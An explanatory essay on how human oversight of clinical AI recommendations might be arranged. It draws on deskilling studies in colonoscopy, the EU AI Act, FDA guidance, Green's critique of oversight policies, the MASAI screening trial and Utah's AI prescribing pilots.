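Other changes during the same period could have contributed to the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre España, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The actual increase was probably larger, because the study left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI arrived. Doctors who were tired or hurried from the extra work might have found fewer adenomas even if they had never used AI.

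Patients examined after the introduction were also slightly younger and more often male. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. But they did not know why more than a third of the patients had been referred, so they could not fully account for differences in risk.

The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, at 0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after, so the doctors may have missed mainly less dangerous growths. They also seem unlikely to have lost much of 28 years' skill in three months. They may have become used to the marks on the screen and looked less carefully on days without them. That would be easier to reverse than a real loss of skill, but just as bad for patients seen on those days.

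A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of patients before they had AI and 27.2% after they lost it. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, but the rates before and after AI did not clearly differ after adjustment for differences between patients. These doctors had also gained more than a year of practice, which could have hidden a small loss of skill.

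The two studies may not conflict as much as they seem to. The Polish study counted adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian trial ignored growths smaller than 5 millimetres, so it could have missed a decline in finding them. The Norwegian doctors also worked without AI throughout the last phase and had time to readjust, whereas the Polish doctors had it on some days and not on others. A doctor who alternates like this might look less carefully when the AI is off, even if their skill is unchanged.

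## How should human oversight of AI recommendations be arranged?

Most laws on human oversight require that someone be able to intervene when an AI is wrong, but few require evidence that the interventions help. This matters because reviewers often reject good advice and accept bad advice.

### What the rules require

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on AI. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and some tools for courts. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must design these systems so that the people who oversee them can:

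- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- bring the system to a safe stop

The article requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, but it does not require a person to approve every decision. A closed-loop ventilator with alarms and a stop button could therefore comply in principle. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two qualified people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border control.

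None of these requirements applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The law firm Taylor Wessing confirms that medical devices fall under the later date. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Commission can also relax the requirements for products already covered by equally protective safety laws.

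*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal analysis, argues that the Act's duty on automation bias will be hard to enforce. It also criticises the Act for focusing on AI providers and doing too little about design and working conditions as causes of the bias. The trial in Pakistan supports the worry that awareness is not enough, since physicians who had taken a course on evaluating AI output still did much worse when given faulty advice.

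In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can escape that regulation partly because a clinician is able to check it. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a continuous heart trace.
2. It works from medical information such as records, test results and guidelines.
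3. It supports a health professional's judgement and does not replace or direct it.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, and so not rely primarily on the software.

Software for urgent decisions fails the last condition, because a clinician probably won't have time to review anything. A program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble may therefore be exempt from regulation, but one that predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours is not. Software that analyses the breathing signal from a ventilator would fail the first condition.

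The FDA is right about urgency, but its fourth condition concerns what the software is intended to make possible, not what clinicians do. The FDA recommends that developers describe the algorithm, the data behind it and its test results in plain language, and point out any information missing for the particular patient. It adds that some developers may need to test usability, but it does not ask any developer to show that clinicians catch errors. In Jabbour's experiment, clinicians who could see that a model was relying on the wrong part of an X-ray mostly followed it anyway.

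Covington (2026), a law firm, reports that critics had called the 2022 version of this guidance unnecessarily restrictive. Under the current version, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that offers only one recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI. According to Covington, the FDA would judge risk by how strongly the software directs people or acts by itself, and by the consequences of a wrong output. The FDA also suggested assessing such devices somewhat as medical schools and hospitals assess physicians.

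The best-known case against relying on human review is Green's (2021) *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, which examines 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look safe enough to adopt.

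One of Green's examples is a Wisconsin case about COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending. The state's supreme court had doubts about the score's accuracy and fairness, but allowed it in sentencing as long as judges used their discretion. Green argues that the court had little evidence for accepting the score with a judge's oversight if it would not accept it without. He also describes how Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "a horrible investigation", although he had said that the software was wrong 96% of the time.

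Green argues persuasively that anyone who relies on human review should have to show that it works, but he goes further than the evidence when he treats failure as nearly universal. The Allegheny County screeners caught many wrong scores, as he acknowledges, and the judge in Dane County later did better than the algorithm. He also criticises only human judgement on individual decisions. He wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence for any human review they propose, and to obtain public approval before using the algorithm. He would have them repair or drop any algorithm that is too faulty to trust.

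### Approval of every case

In the most familiar arrangement, a physician must review and accept each recommendation before anyone acts on it. This makes sense when the AI is new to the hospital, when the physician has useful information that the AI lacks, or when a mistake can't be undone. High stakes alone don't justify it, because reviewers can overrule correct recommendations as well as wrong ones.

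Hospitals could find out how many errors their reviewers catch by planting some. Airports do something similar with baggage scanners, whose software occasionally adds the image of a weapon to an ordinary bag to see whether the screener notices. A hospital could show reviewers a wrong recommendation that the AI had made in the past, then reveal the test as soon as they had decided, before anyone acted on it. If 20 physicians each saw five planted errors in a month and caught 30% of them altogether, the standard error would be

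√(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) ≈ 0.046

or about 4.6 percentage points. One month would therefore be enough to tell a department that catches a third of errors from one that catches two-thirds. Measuring how many correct answers the reviewers spoil would take ordinary cases in which the right answer later became clear. Frequent tests could also make physicians more suspicious of good advice, so the hospital would have to measure both.

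Requiring a physician to approve the AI's recommendations becomes harder to justify as the AI improves. It also makes patients wait, which would matter most in a hospital where the right physician is available only once a day.

### The AI's answer as the default

A hospital can instead let the AI's recommendation stand unless a clinician gives a reason for changing it. A workable version might go like this:

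1. The hospital lists acceptable reasons, such as a wrong entry in the record, a relevant fact that the AI did not have, or a patient who refuses the treatment.
2. A clinician who overrides the AI picks a reason and adds a sentence of explanation. "Other" is on the list, because nobody can list every broken leg in advance.
3. Auditors who took no part in the decisions regularly check whether the overrides under each reason were right.
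4. The hospital gives the AI any missing fact that keeps turning up, and removes reasons that lead to worse decisions.

Grove and Meehl proposed something close to this in 1996, when they knew of no test of it. Green lists written justifications and supervisors' approval among the practices that researchers still need to evaluate. The nearest evidence comes from Allegheny County, where screeners needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss calls labelled highest-risk. They still dismissed some, but the requirement may have led them to investigate others that were labelled highest-risk by mistake. Extra paperwork may discourage good overrides as well as bad ones.

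The main attraction of recording a reason for each override is that the hospital could learn which reasons to trust long before it learned which physicians to trust. If 50 physicians each override the AI 20 times a year, and the overrides are spread evenly over five reasons, each reason has 200 cases. If 65% of the overrides for one reason turn out to be right, the standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 200), or about 3.4 points. The auditors would still be unable to see some outcomes, so for many cases the best they could do is have specialists judge both answers without knowing which was the AI's.

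European rules could discourage this arrangement. Green reports that, under official guidance in the EU and Britain, an algorithm's decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with it too often. Rubber-stamping is a reasonable concern, but agreement is a poor measure of it, since a reviewer who overrules few answers can do more good than one who overrules many. An agency that told its staff to disagree more often could easily make their decisions worse.

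### Choosing which cases a person sees

Reviewers have limited time, so software could direct them to the cases in which they are most likely to help. Researchers call this "learning to defer". Let *a* be the chance that the AI is wrong about a certain kind of case, *b* the chance that the physician is wrong, *L* the harm that a wrong answer does, and *c* the cost of the physician's time on the same scale. The software hands the case to the physician when

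(*a* − *b*) × *L* > *c*

Suppose a wrong answer costs 100 and the physician's time costs 2. If the AI is wrong in 30% of cases of one kind and the physician in 25%, handing those cases to the physician saves an average of 5 per case, which is more than the 2 it costs. If the AI is wrong in 40% and the physician in 45%, the AI should keep the case even though it is very unsure. If the AI is wrong in 10% and the physician in only 3%, the physician should take the case even though the AI is fairly confident. Many systems hand over whichever cases the AI is least sure about, as the one in Zeltzer's study seems to have done. This method is safer than guessing, but it ignores whether people find the same cases hard. When missed illnesses and false alarms do different amounts of harm, the calculation has to count them separately.

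To estimate *a* and *b*, the software needs past cases that include the AI's answer, a physician's answer and the correct answer. Dvijotham and colleagues at Google tested such a system in a 2023 *Nature Medicine* paper. It learned the range of AI scores for which it should defer to clinicians. On past scans from British breast screening, it produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual two readers and an arbiter, missed no more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%.

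Those clinicians had read the scans as part of their ordinary work, before the system existed. Radiologists who received only the difficult scans might become more alert or more tired, and either would change *b*. The estimates also go out of date whenever the hospital updates the AI. The software can't identify kinds of patient that were missing from its data, so it may confidently keep a case that a person should see.

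The Swedish MASAI trial tested a simpler version on real patients, randomising about 106,000 women who came for breast screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan, as is normal in Sweden. In the other group, an AI first scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans with scores up to 9, and two read those with a 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the AI marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring scans. Hernström and colleagues reported most of the results in 2025, and Gommers and colleagues added the cancers found between screenings in 2026.

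| Outcome | AI sets the number of readers | Two readers for every scan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists using the AI did 44% less reading and found more cancers. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused trouble. The cancers that appear between screenings are a better test, since screening missed many of them. There were 12% fewer of these with the AI. Chance could explain that difference, but the confidence interval (35% fewer to 18% more) ruled out the 20% increase that the researchers had decided in advance would be unacceptable.

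MASAI is the strongest evidence for any arrangement in this section. However, the AI both determined how many radiologists read each scan and showed them where to look, so we can't tell which change led to the extra cancers being found. A radiologist still read every scan, so the trial supports halving, but not eliminating, the human effort on low-risk scans. It tested only one AI in one country's screening programme.

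### The person answers first

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may never form an independent opinion. A hospital can prevent this by having the physician record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Green cites experiments in which making such a preliminary decision helped people use an algorithm's advice, but it had no visible advantage in Everett's trial.

One reason may be that answering first doesn't tell physicians how to combine the two opinions. They can still count the same shadow on an X-ray twice because both opinions rely on it, or stick to their own first answer. It may work better to accept the answer when physician and AI agree, and otherwise have another physician decide without knowing which answer came from the AI. The AI should not see the physician's answer before giving its own, because it may repeat it, as it often did in Everett's trial.

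This takes as much of the physician's time as having no AI at all, and more when the physician and the AI disagree. A hospital could manage it for a few high-stakes decisions, or for a random sample of ordinary ones. If it sampled one case in 20, it would have 500 cases out of every 10,000 in which the physician and the AI had answered separately. Once the right answers were known, the hospital could see where each tends to go wrong. Software needs that information to choose which cases to send to people. Physicians would also get some regular practice without the AI, though nobody has shown that one case in 20 is enough to preserve a skill.

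### Checking samples and watching the whole system

Utah is trying out an arrangement in which people check less as an AI builds up a record. In October 2026 the state approved a pilot in which an AI from a company called Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments from a short list of creams and gels. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review:

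| Patients | What the physician does |
| --- | --- |
| 1st to 100th | Approves each prescription before it is issued |
| 101st to 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample |

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months from the launch. It states that Utah does not endorse the product, and that patients who are physically harmed keep any legal remedies the agreement doesn't expressly waive.

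If a physician would notice every mistake, 100 approvals without an objection suggest that the AI's error rate is below about 3%. At a 3% error rate, the chance of seeing no mistakes in 100 prescriptions would be 0.97^100, or about 5%. After 500 patients, the same calculation gives about 0.6%. But if the physician noticed only 30% of mistakes, an AI that was wrong in 10% of cases would have the same 5% chance of getting through 100 prescriptions without an objection. The early stages would be far more informative if physicians chose a treatment for some of the patients before they saw the AI's choice.

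An undetected error rate of 0.6% is probably tolerable for acne creams but would not be for a blood thinner. The number of reviews before each stage should therefore depend on how much harm a mistake can do, and the cutoffs at the 100th and 500th patients are arbitrary.

An older Utah pilot covers more serious drugs. Since January 2026, an AI from Doctronic has handled prescription renewals for conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians verify the first 250 renewals in each drug class, then review a random sample of about 10%. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page says the AI can't issue new prescriptions, handle controlled or addictive drugs, or change a treatment plan. PYMNTS's *Utah Tests Allowing AI to OK Prescription Refills Without Physician Signoff* adds that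 the system logs every decision and escalates any case outside its limits.

Sampling is good at finding common problems. Suppose reviewers check 100 decisions a week and the AI's error rate doubles from 5% to 10%. The expected number of errors in the sample rises from 5 to 10, while chance usually moves the count by about 2. The reviewers would probably notice within a week or two. A physician who sees five of the AI's decisions a week would go from about one error a month to two, and might not notice for a year.

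Reviewing a sample of decisions works less well for rare problems. If a faulty update causes a dangerous dose in one renewal out of 200, and reviewers check 10% of renewals, about ten patients will receive such a dose for each one that turns up in the sample. Tracking simple statistics across all decisions can help. A sudden rise in the average dose, or in the share of patients with a blank entry for kidney function, would show up within a day without anyone reading individual cases. The people doing the monitoring also need to track what happens to patients afterwards, because reviewers who share the AI's mistaken beliefs will approve its mistakes, as most specialists would have approved tight glucose control in 2005.

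Monitoring protects patients only if someone can act on it. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter about the Doctronic pilot. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that they strongly recommended suspending it. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) followed the next day, and the pilot was still running in October. Whether or not the board was right about the danger, the dispute would have been easier to settle if the state had published in advance how many errors, of what severity, would stop the pilot, and who would decide. Researchers normally set such limits before a large drug trial, when nobody yet has a result to defend.

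The AI Act will also require companies to have a plan for monitoring high-risk systems after sale, and the European Union has told the Commission to publish a template by September 2027. A company's plan is unlikely to be enough for a hospital, because the hospital's patients may differ from those on whom the company tested its system.

### Reasons to keep a person when the AI is better on average

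Emanuel and his co-authors may be right that AI alone will soon give more accurate answers than physicians using AI. If so, there would still be reasons to keep people involved, but most don't require a physician to approve each answer.

An AI that was accurate in one hospital may not be accurate in another, or in the same hospital after its patients change. Rapid fluids for sepsis, for example, had very different results in Detroit and Zambia. No individual physician can reliably detect such a shift, so the AI's accuracy should be monitored separately for each hospital and each main group of patients. A new hospital should begin with closer checks, even if the AI has an excellent record elsewhere. Clinicians can help by reporting patients who are plainly unlike those on whom the AI was tested.

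Monitoring is also the main defence against software faults. Staff in Allegheny County eventually found that their system was misreading records, but a daily count of zeros might have exposed the fault much sooner. Case-by-case review is a useful second defence when reviewers can see the true inputs, as the county's screeners could, but it is almost useless when they see only what the faulty software displays.

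The case for checking each decision is strongest when errors are rare and severe, because monitoring finds them only after they have hurt someone. Suppose an AI makes one fatal mistake in 10,000 recommendations, and each check takes five minutes. Reviewing all 10,000 takes about 830 hours, which would be a reasonable amount of time to spend saving a life if the reviewer always caught the mistake. If the reviewer caught only 30% of such mistakes, saving a life would take nearly 2,800 hours on average, and the reviewer would also spoil some correct recommendations. It is usually better to limit what the AI can do without a person. For example, Nolla's AI can't prescribe pills, and Doctronic's can't prescribe opioids. An automatic dose limit applies equally reliably to every request, and a physician can concentrate on the few that exceed it.

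Patients' values do need attention case by case. An AI can estimate that removing a breathing tube today carries a 15% risk of having to put it back, but it can't settle whether that risk is worth a day less on the ventilator, because the answer depends on the patient. Finding the answer takes a conversation with the patient or family more than a check on the AI's accuracy. A physician who overrides the AI based on what patients generally want may be as wrong as the AI was. The patient, or a relative who knows them, should have the last word on such questions, whether the AI or a physician estimates the risks.

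Drug Topics (2026) quotes an expert who explains that a Doctronic physician will remain the named prescriber even when the AI decides independently. The physician would be in the odd position of being accountable for decisions they had never seen. This resembles Green's warning that the person nearest to the mistake takes the blame for a system that others designed and chose. Doctronic has reduced the problem by accepting liability for the company as well as its physicians. Axios notes that elsewhere it is largely unsettled who is liable for an AI's errors.

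Accountability requires a person or organisation with the power to change or stop the system, and a way for patients to complain, but not a signature on every prescription. People may feel they are owed a human judge for some decisions, such as a prison sentence, even if a machine would be more accurate. Several laws compromise by letting the machine decide and allowing anyone affected to ask for a human review. Green objects that many people won't know about this right or have the means to use it, and that the harm may be done before the review is finished. An appeal would do little for a patient refused a renewal of heart medication unless a physician could hear it the same day.
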